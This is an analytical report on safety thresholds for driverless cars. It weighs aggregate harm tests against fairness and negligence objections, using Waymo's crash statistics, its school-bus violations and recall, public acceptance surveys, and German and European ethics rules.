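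The expected total can in principle include such an event. Suppose a fleet normally saves 250 lives a year but could receive a flawed update that kills 5,000 people before engineers withdraw it. If the chance of this is 1% per year, it adds 50 expected deaths a year, and the fleet still saves 200 lives on balance. At 6% it adds 300, and the fleet does more harm than good. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95% in the first case and 73% in the second, so five such years would be only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one. Advocates can recommend sending updates to a few cars first to limit the damage, but that is a fixed engineering rule that a regulator would want whatever the estimated total.

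### Harms that a lower total can conceal

Some objections to using net harm as the test would remain even if harm could be measured perfectly. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. They want no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups, such as children, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin.

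A defender of the aggregate test would say that there is no particular reason to consider the present distribution of danger fair, and that refusing the cars would let 1,000 occupants die to save 100 pedestrians. The regulator could also give pedestrian deaths more weight in the total, or make the company spend part of its gains on protecting pedestrians. But the cars would still be approved if each pedestrian death counted as two occupant deaths. Reversing the decision would take a weight above ten, which would be close to a ban on transferring risk.

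Some transfers are defects that can be repaired. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves total deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. An aggregate test would approve the fleet, but the same test applied to the fault would require a repair, because programming the cars to stop for school buses would save lives at little cost. The example is a good objection to approving a fleet once and ignoring it afterwards, but a weaker objection to adding up harms if the calculation is repeated for each possible improvement, as ALARP requires.

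Negligent driving raises a different problem because the law judges each act separately. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They argue that a computer that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian should be held to the same standard as a person, and that the manufacturer should be responsible. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through stop signs, which suggests that the American regulator also objects to cars designed to drive illegally.

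The advocate's best reply is to separate permission to operate from liability for harm. A hospital that lowers its death rate still has to compensate a patient whose surgeon operated on the wrong leg, but nobody proposes closing the hospital. Similarly, a court can hold a robotaxi company liable for a death while the regulator lets the fleet keep running. This reply works less well for a known fault than for an isolated mistake. If the company knows that its software breaks a traffic law and doesn't fix it, every car will repeat the offence, and the company can treat damages as a business cost.

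Koopman and Widen are just as critical of companies that count only the crashes they caused. They describe a fleet that brakes so unpredictably that other drivers hit it twice as often as they would hit a human-driven car, although the law blames the other driver each time. They want a fleet to beat human drivers both on crashes for which it is at fault and on all crashes together. The second comparison is an aggregate measure, and it would reveal a danger in this example that a test of legal fault would miss.

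Their remaining conditions concern companies and regulators. Manufacturers should follow the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require them to do. Regulators should examine each dangerous behaviour separately, as they already do in American recalls. Companies should not shift blame onto a nearby person. After the 2018 death in Arizona, investigators found that the test driver had not been paying attention and that Uber had a poor safety culture. The driver received probation, and Uber faced no criminal charge.

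Koopman and Widen treat positive risk balance as necessary, because driverless cars that do more harm than human drivers have not delivered the benefit that justified them. They treat it as insufficient because a regulator cannot confirm it at the start, and because cars that reduce total harm can still cause harm that is unfair or negligent. The lack of early evidence supports extra safeguards even for someone who cares only about total harm. The objection to unfair or negligent harm depends partly on a prediction that the public will reject it.

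### Ten times safer overall and never worse anywhere

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people bereaved or seriously injured in road crashes, proposed a strict threshold in June 2026 that answers some of these objections. Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) sets out the group's "Gain and Guard Rule". Driverless cars would have to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average across all the operational design domains approved for them, and no more dangerous than human drivers in any one of those domains. A company could not offset a bad record in city streets at night with an excellent one on motorways.

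Ten times safer means 90% fewer crashes, the same bar that RAND warned against. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal and endorses it, explains that the organisation would reduce the harm from delay by allowing cars that are two or four times safer to operate in supervised pilot projects, so that developers could keep learning from real traffic. Full commercial deployment would have to wait for the tenfold improvement. The pilots address the half of RAND's argument that concerns learning, but they do little about the slow spread of the cars, which accounted for most of the lives lost to waiting in the simplified model.

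The "never worse" condition is hard to check because it requires splitting a small number of deaths among many domains. At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, confirming the condition for a single domain would take about 300 million miles without a death, and confirming it for 20 domains would take 6 billion. Changing Lanes warns that one unlucky crash in a small domain could disqualify a good system everywhere, but that a regulator who dismissed such crashes as chance could miss a bad system. It suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, and agreeing in advance how much data is needed to reach a verdict.

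The proposal also requires companies to show that their cars detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. Testers can measure this on a track, so regulators could check for one source of risk transfer well before they could confirm a change in total deaths.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China, each of whom judged either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Participants saw a range of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept them. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. The comparison implied that people wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which Insurance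 Journal (2018) translates into 75–80% fewer deaths. The researchers set a "broadly acceptable" level at one-hundredth of current traffic risk. Their participants were a convenience sample, so they may not represent China as a whole.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half would accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human-driven vehicles, but only about 1 in 455,000 from self-driving ones. Averaged over several acceptance rates, the fatal risk people would accept from human-driven vehicles was 5.5 times the risk they would accept from self-driving ones in South Korea, and 4.7 times in China. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

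In two follow-up experiments, researchers told students that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. On a ten-point scale, 292 Chinese students rated their trust in a human taxi driver at 6.4 and in the self-driving car at 5.4. Among 273 South Korean students, willingness to ride was 6.1 for the human-driven taxi and 4.6 for the self-driving one. The researchers then asked 120 more South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. Their willingness to ride was 5.6, which did not differ significantly from the figure for the human driver. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference, so this only weakly confirms the four-to-five-times result.

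Shariff and colleagues ran three surveys of American consumers, with 4,566 usable responses. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer, the level at which cars would go on sale under RAND's permissive policy.

The median respondent in the same survey believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded safer cars. Respondents could not report being worse than average on this scale, so the second survey asked 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) draws on similar findings to explain that the slogan "safer than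 the average driver" persuades so few people because most do not see themselves as average.

Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In the third survey, Shariff and colleagues told half of the 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. The average self-ranking in that group fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. The group also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but its demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overall, participants wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

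British answers are less extreme, perhaps because the question compares the car with a better driver. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* found that 3.7% of respondents would use a driverless car if it was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver, 36.8% if it was as safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer, and three in four if it was much safer.

Public opposition does not necessarily weaken with time. AAA Foundation (2026) found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and private driverless cars between 2019 and 2025, but more comfortable with driverless trains and subways.

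### Whether a regulator should follow the surveys

A legal threshold based on these answers would, if applied consistently, ban ordinary cars. South Korea's road death rate was about eight times what half of the South Korean participants would accept from human-driven vehicles, and China's was about 90 times the equivalent Chinese figure. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more danger than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of driving. They say their results are not meant for immediate regulatory use, and acknowledge that requiring self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones could keep them from getting the experience they need to become that safe.

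Many of the questions also concerned riding in automated vehicles, which people can refuse to do. Someone who would ride only in a car that is 90% safer can avoid less safe ones without stopping a neighbour from using them. Pedestrians and cyclists cannot choose whether to share the road with these cars, so the regulator has more reason to heed their objections. But they may be less demanding, because one study found that they viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

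Public reluctance still affects the number of lives saved, and an aggregate test can account for it through the adoption rate. It weakens RAND's argument less than one might expect from the 11% figure. In the simplified model, driverless cars take over 2% of miles each year, so if willing riders travel as much as other people, the first 11% would provide enough riders for five and a half years. By then the cars would be almost 40% safer than human drivers and should attract more people.

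The case for consulting the public is stronger on how to distribute the risk, because no measurement can settle whether saving 1,000 occupants justifies 100 extra pedestrian deaths. The UK government commissioned research in which members of the public discussed their expectations on such questions, published as the Department for Transport's *public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Because the 2024 Act had already fixed the legal minimum, the public's views could justify a stricter standard but not a looser one.

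## Waymo's crash record and its school bus violations

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven enough miles for an aggregate outcome test to give a clear result on injuries. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. But from September 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal regardless of a driver's overall safety record.

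### How the human benchmark works

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of driverless cars. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates for the counties it serves, limited to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets.

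Several corrections make Waymo's crash rate comparable with that of human drivers. For example, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but the total distance driven includes both cars. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's record with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

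Location matters too. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in a city's suburbs and six times in its centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that split its miles evenly between the two areas would have 4 crashes per million miles if it drove exactly as they do. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its own cars go:

expected crashes = Σ mᵢ × bᵢ,

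where mᵢ is the distance Waymo drove in area i and bᵢ is the human rate there. Finally, American police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury count by 0.68. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag.

The published rates imply about 58 expected serious crashes and three actual ones, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Chance has a large effect on a count this low. Waymo reports a 95% confidence interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of independent rare events vary. If the fleet's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, it would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and if the average were 0.6, it would have a 2.5% chance of three or more. Those two averages are the ends of the interval, which corresponds to roughly 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than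 expected. For injuries of any severity, the counts are larger, about 183 actual against 1,024 expected, and the interval narrows to between 79% and 85% fewer.

These intervals cover only chance, so they don't reflect any error in the benchmark. But without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. For serious crashes, even at the unfavourable end of the interval, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to eliminate the difference.

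Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles. The reduction is still 96% over almost five times that distance. The main types of injury crash through June 2026 were as follows.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
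|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Pedestrians and cyclists benefit about as much as other road users, so at this level of detail there is no sign of the risk transfer that worries Koopman and Widen, though no category separates children from other pedestrians. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. The fleet still has about half as many of these as human drivers, even though the category would include drivers who ran into a robotaxi because it braked unexpectedly.

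### What the record leaves open

The comparison covers ordinary streets in five urban areas where snow is rare. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Quartz, a business news site, reports that analysts also point to the advance mapping of roads and the small number of severe crashes, and that critics want more independent evaluations. Their concern is reasonable but limited, because the law requires Waymo to report crashes, and the company publishes the list of cases and the other data an outsider needs to repeat the calculation. However, the mileage used as the denominator of every rate still comes from Waymo.

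The comparison group is everyone who drives in those counties, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says that nobody has mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone, so it can compare its cars with such drivers only in collision-avoidance tests. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having newer vehicles seems to explain little of its advantage.

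Extra travel is unlikely to cancel the benefit either. Waymo writes that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that figure is too low. A service with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive about five and a half times the distance it replaced before injury crashes increased.

A more serious limitation is that the totals combine every version of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for statistical conclusions. But a fault introduced by one update and removed by another would hardly affect the average, and regulators need to find such faults quickly.

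Waymo also acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock estimated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would require 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times what Waymo has driven.

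The category of serious crashes includes deaths, so anywhere from none to all three of the fleet's serious crashes may have been fatal. Its rate of fatal crashes could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the Waymo software in place of one driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation of known crashes cannot include any new kind that the software might cause.

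Waymo writes that it uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is safe enough before the release goes on the road. It then uses these totals to check those decisions. Waymo also writes that the data do not establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### The violations and the recall

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out, and another arm was extended in front to control where children cross. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week,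 the agency thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause of the violations. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly concluded that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The software was in effect weighing the duty to keep clear against the duty to stay still for the bus. Waymo fixed this by preventing the software from putting the first duty above the second, which turned a trade-off into something closer to a fixed rule.

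Waymo installed the new software on its cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded a series of violations with cameras on its buses. The district listed 19 incidents in a letter, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the letter's description of one car that passed "while the student was still in the road". Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the incidents came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet.

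The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students usually travel to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. The company reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

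The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). At least one of the new violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo met a school bus in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who helps the cars with confusing scenes, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. An update to the driving software alone would not have corrected that answer. Five other vehicles also passed the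 bus, and nobody was hurt.

Two federal investigations continue. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, has not published a probable cause. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That pattern is worrying, but opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The number of incidents it identified is confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child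 near a school in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) reports that the child's injuries were minor.

### Rare harm to children against the cost of grounding the fleet

Violations like these barely affect the total number of injuries. In March, when its cars were driving over four million miles a week, Waymo (2026) estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or about 46 a year. Suppose the fleet illegally passed 100 school buses a year and seriously injured a child once in every 1,000 passes. That would add a tenth of a serious injury a year. Even if the regulator gave a child's injury a hundred times the weight of any other, the violations would count as only 10 serious injuries a year, far fewer than the crashes prevented.

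The first argument for enforcing the rule anyway is that the one in 1,000 is an invented figure and little is known about the real risk. Waymo stresses that there were no collisions, but by the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a risk as high as one in eight per pass. The company also argues that the cars' sensors were fully working and could still detect people. That helps a child who is in view, but one who steps out from in front of the bus may be hidden until the last moment, and a car that has not stopped has only its sensors and brakes to avoid a collision. The law protects that child by keeping traffic still whether or not anyone has seen a person.

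The fault was also in software that the whole fleet shared, so a regulator relying on injury totals would have detected it only after children were hit. The violations gave a warning weeks after the faulty release, while the totals still showed nothing wrong. A rule about conduct is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about total harm. Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleet, which endangers only children at school buses, also suggests this.

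Grounding the whole fleet would be different, because people would still need to travel. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, including 0.2 fewer serious ones. If NHTSA had taken the cars off the road from the day it opened its investigation until the fix was complete, they would have driven about nine million fewer miles. If human drivers had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 27 more injury crashes, two of them serious. A suspension until the regulator was satisfied would have lasted more than a year. At four million miles a week, a year's suspension would mean about 640 more injury crashes, including about 42 serious ones.

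Those numbers are probably too high, because some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and people who drive themselves do not cover the empty miles that a robotaxi travels between customers. But unless illegal passes are much more dangerous than anyone has shown, a year's grounding would prevent more serious injuries than it caused only if it caused a very small fraction of the number estimated.

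Waymo's claim that its cars now do better than people around school buses is plausible, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning. Nobody outside the company can check the claim without knowing how many stopped buses the cars have encountered. NHTSA asked for that number, vehicle by vehicle, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The comparison matters less than it seems, though, because drivers who pass a stopped school bus are breaking the law. The UN rules and Britain use the standard of a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

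Suspending service during school travel times, as the Austin district requested, would cause far fewer extra crashes than grounding the fleet. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles, or around 310,000 a week if the fleet drives four million. If a fifth of those fall within school travel times, suspending them would lead to about one extra injury crash every six weeks and one extra serious crash in nearly two years. That increase is small enough to justify a suspension that would remove an unmeasured danger to children and end once engineers fixed the fault.

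Waymo has since accepted a similar restriction. In 2026 it stopped using freeways after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and it stayed off them until it had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo (2026) reports that it began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The injury comparison excludes freeways, so this fault, like the one with school buses, would not have appeared in the company's headline figures.

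### The American rule on driving behaviour

NHTSA treated the school bus violations as a defect because the United States has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive, though the agency has considered one for years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and assess safe performance, and its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national program of evaluation and oversight.

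In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, announced work on binding requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning situations a car must handle properly, and a test for each. Morrison wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

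The work is at an early stage. The first formal step, a notice asking the public how to assess these vehicles, was due in October 2026, and a proposal with tests would follow. The government classes the measure as deregulatory. It would introduce new tests, but companies now face laws that vary by state, and NHTSA is removing older requirements, such as brake pedals in cars that no human will drive. In September, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from NACTO, an association of city transport departments, responded to a request for input on the agency's wider framework for automated vehicles.

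American law pushes NHTSA towards fixed thresholds. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the standards must be objective and measurable enough for them to tell whether their vehicles comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, reminded NHTSA of this in comments on the UN's draft rules. A safety case that an official has to judge would not fit easily into this system, and neither would an instruction to drive like a careful human.

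A school bus test with one simple layout might have missed the Waymo fault. Testers could park a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and fail any car that moved before the arm went back in. But the fault arose only when the software classified the car as being in the bus's way. A car that wrongly drives on once in 1,000 encounters would also have a 98% chance of passing 20 test runs in a row. The test would have to include the remote assistants, since the car on 12 January stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it false information. Manufacturers would also have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the relevant software, since a pass in July would not have applied to the release of 20 August.

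NHTSA also plans to choose measures of how well vehicles perform each competency in service. For school buses, the natural measure is illegal passes per stopped bus encountered. This rate would reveal a faulty update long before injury totals could, but only if companies had to report encounters as well as violations.

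## Germany's ethics rules and the morality of adding up harms

A regulator who compares the injuries a robotaxi fleet prevents with those it causes weighs harm to some people against harm to others. Germany's ethics rules for automated driving make such a comparison a condition of licensing, yet they also forbid offsetting victims against one another. The rules appear in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a 14-member commission that the German transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge led the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The concept of positive risk balance comes from this report, so anyone who certifies cars by total harm has to address the apparent contradiction.

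### Licensing a fleet and programming a crash

Under rule 2, licensing automated driving can be justified only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Rule 3 adds that unavoidable residual risks are no reason to prohibit automated cars if the overall balance of risks is positive. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry in particular has since used this balance as its guide to acceptable safety.

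Rule 9 concerns crashes that a car cannot avoid. It prohibits choosing between people by age, sex or physical condition, and offsetting victims against one another. It also forbids people who create the risks of travel from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may still be justifiable under the rule.

Suppose human drivers kill 3,000 people a year in a country and automated cars would kill 2,000. If 200 of those 2,000 would have survived with human drivers, licensing the automated cars would save 1,200 people and kill 200 others. No German authority could order the killing of 200 people to save 1,200. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save other people.

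The Ethics Commission replies that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers program a car. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on it, told Just Auto that the hijacked plane holds real people whom the authorities can identify, whereas general programming reduces casualties without singling anyone out beforehand. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

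This reply works only if the programming reduces the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". Suppose a car with failed brakes must hit either one person or a group of five, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car always hits the person standing alone, each has a one in six chance of dying. If it chooses at random, each has a one in two chance, so all six have reason to accept the first rule in advance. But people who usually cycle alone know they will rarely be in the larger group. A rule of hitting the fewest people would regularly steer cars towards them, so they could object to it before any crash happened.

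The same reasoning can justify a licence that lowers the risk to each person, but Rule 2 requires only a lower total. The two rules are consistent if a fleet makes everyone safer, but they conflict if it makes most people safer and some people less safe. Rule 5 helps by calling for as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, though the lowest risk an automated car can achieve might still be higher than the risk from a human driver.

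The Ethics Commission refuses to extend its argument to emergencies. It considers every killing by an automated vehicle a wrong, and holds that nobody has a duty to be sacrificed for others. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many survive. However, the manufacturer is not always liable for a killing. A manufacturer whose airbag inflates improperly and kills someone is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to prevent this, and the report applies the same principle to driving software. This resembles ALARP, so a manufacturer would need to show reasonable effort as well as lower total harm.

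In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the report helped lead to Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act. The Act gives human life the highest priority in an unavoidable crash and bars weighting people by personal characteristics.

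### A limit for each category of road user

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by a group of 14 experts advising the European Commission, starts from the same minimum as the German report, that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. It adds a rule about distribution, that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should face greater risk than with conventional driving. Cleaner air or less congestion cannot make up for an increase in physical harm.

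Both conditions apply to every new model and every update, so a company could not defend a bad software release by citing its whole fleet's good record. The release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses might have breached the recommendation even while the company's total injuries stayed low. But the listed categories are broad, and a danger to children could go unnoticed in the figures for all pedestrians.

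Bonnefon and colleagues also want automated cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists' share of deaths exceeds their share of time on the road, policymakers could require cars to slow down near them or give them more space. They accept that this may leave less space for other people, provided that the total harm to any other category does not rise above its present level. This baseline therefore protects each group from becoming worse off without preserving the advantage that some groups have now.

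These recommendations are not law. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, explains that the experts spoke for themselves, not for the Commission. The Commission's 2022 regulation includes a test of overall risk but not the limit for each category.

### 1,000 occupants against 100 pedestrians

*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives an example, which Koopman and Widen later quoted, where automated vehicles lead to 1,000 fewer deaths among car occupants but 100 more among pedestrians. Goodall doubts that this is acceptable, because the vehicles should improve safety for everyone who interacts with them. The same concern applies to severity, since fewer deaths may not justify twice as many disabling injuries.

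The example omits the size of each group, which determines how much danger each person faces. Suppose a country has 40 million people who travel by car and 10 million who only walk.

| Group | People | Deaths a year, human drivers | Deaths a year, automated | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 40 million | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10 in 100,000, falling to 7.5 |
| Pedestrians | 10 million | 500 | 600 | 5 in 100,000, rising to 6 |
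| Both | 50 million | 4,500 | 3,600 | 9 in 100,000, falling to 7.2 |

The automated cars pass a test of total deaths. They also pass HSE's ceiling of 10 in 100,000 for members of the public, because the risk to both groups stays below it. They fail the European experts' rule, because pedestrians are at greater risk than before. The ceiling protects pedestrians very little here, since it would allow 1,000 pedestrian deaths a year, twice the present number.

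Suppose instead that all 50 million people ride and walk equally often. Each person's risk falls from 9 to 7.2 in 100,000, so everyone is safer, although walking has become more dangerous. A rule that protected individuals would allow the cars, but the experts' rule would still prohibit them because it protects categories of road user, and the same person belongs to different categories at different times of day.

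In a third version, people either ride or only walk, as in the first, but all 100 extra deaths occur among 500,000 visually impaired pedestrians whom the cars often fail to notice. Annual deaths in that group rise from 25 to 125, which raises its members' risk from 5 to 25 in 100,000. The average for all pedestrians is still 6 in 100,000, so a regulator who checked only that average would conclude that everyone's risk was within the ceiling.

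| Test | People either ride or walk | Everyone rides and walks | Extra deaths fall on 500,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths in total | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nobody's risk above 10 in 100,000 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No category of road user at greater risk | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No person at greater risk | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The unit of measurement can also change which vehicle appears safer. American figures that Goodall collected for 2008 to 2017 show 0.015 occupant deaths per 100 million passenger miles in buses and 0.28 in cars. Buses killed 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million vehicle miles, though, twice the rate for cars. A regulator who compared deaths per vehicle mile would conclude that replacing cars with buses endangers pedestrians. But if buses carry ten people on average and cars carry 1.5, buses kill 0.16 people outside the vehicle per 100 million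 passenger miles and cars kill 0.53, so the switch would make pedestrians safer.

A rule that protects every category of road user, regardless of the effect on the others, can lead to many more deaths overall. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical fleet that halves all road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. If human drivers killed 30,000 occupants and 6,000 pedestrians a year, the fleet would kill 6,000 occupants and 12,000 pedestrians. Refusing the fleet would save 6,000 pedestrians but let 24,000 more occupants die. A regulator could demand a better design first, but if none were available, it is hard to see how the rule could justify that many deaths.

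### Whether the numbers should count

Philosophers call adding up different people's harms "aggregation", and some of them reject it. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, to give each of the six an equal chance of being saved. He argued that five deaths are not worse for anyone than one death is for the person who dies, and that many people's mild headaches never add up to a migraine for somebody. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he wrote. John T. Sanders explains that the coin would still give everyone an equal chance if ten billion people were on one side.

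An official who took this view could decide whether to license Goodall's fleet by tossing a coin between the 1,000 occupants and the 100 pedestrians. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, accepts a coin toss only when the two groups are almost equal in size, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001. Showing equal respect for each person might then matter more than saving one additional life. This position is more plausible, and under it officials would still use an aggregate test for nearly every real decision.

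Taurek also argued from a choice between saving a stranger's life and saving another person's arm. As Parfit summarises the argument in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), the owner of the arm may save it, and a third party ought to do whatever the owner ought to do, so it cannot be true that the third party ought to save the life. Parfit replies that the owner has a special permission to protect his or her own body, which a third party lacks. Car occupants may prefer their own safety to that of pedestrians, but a regulator is a third party and cannot adopt that preference.

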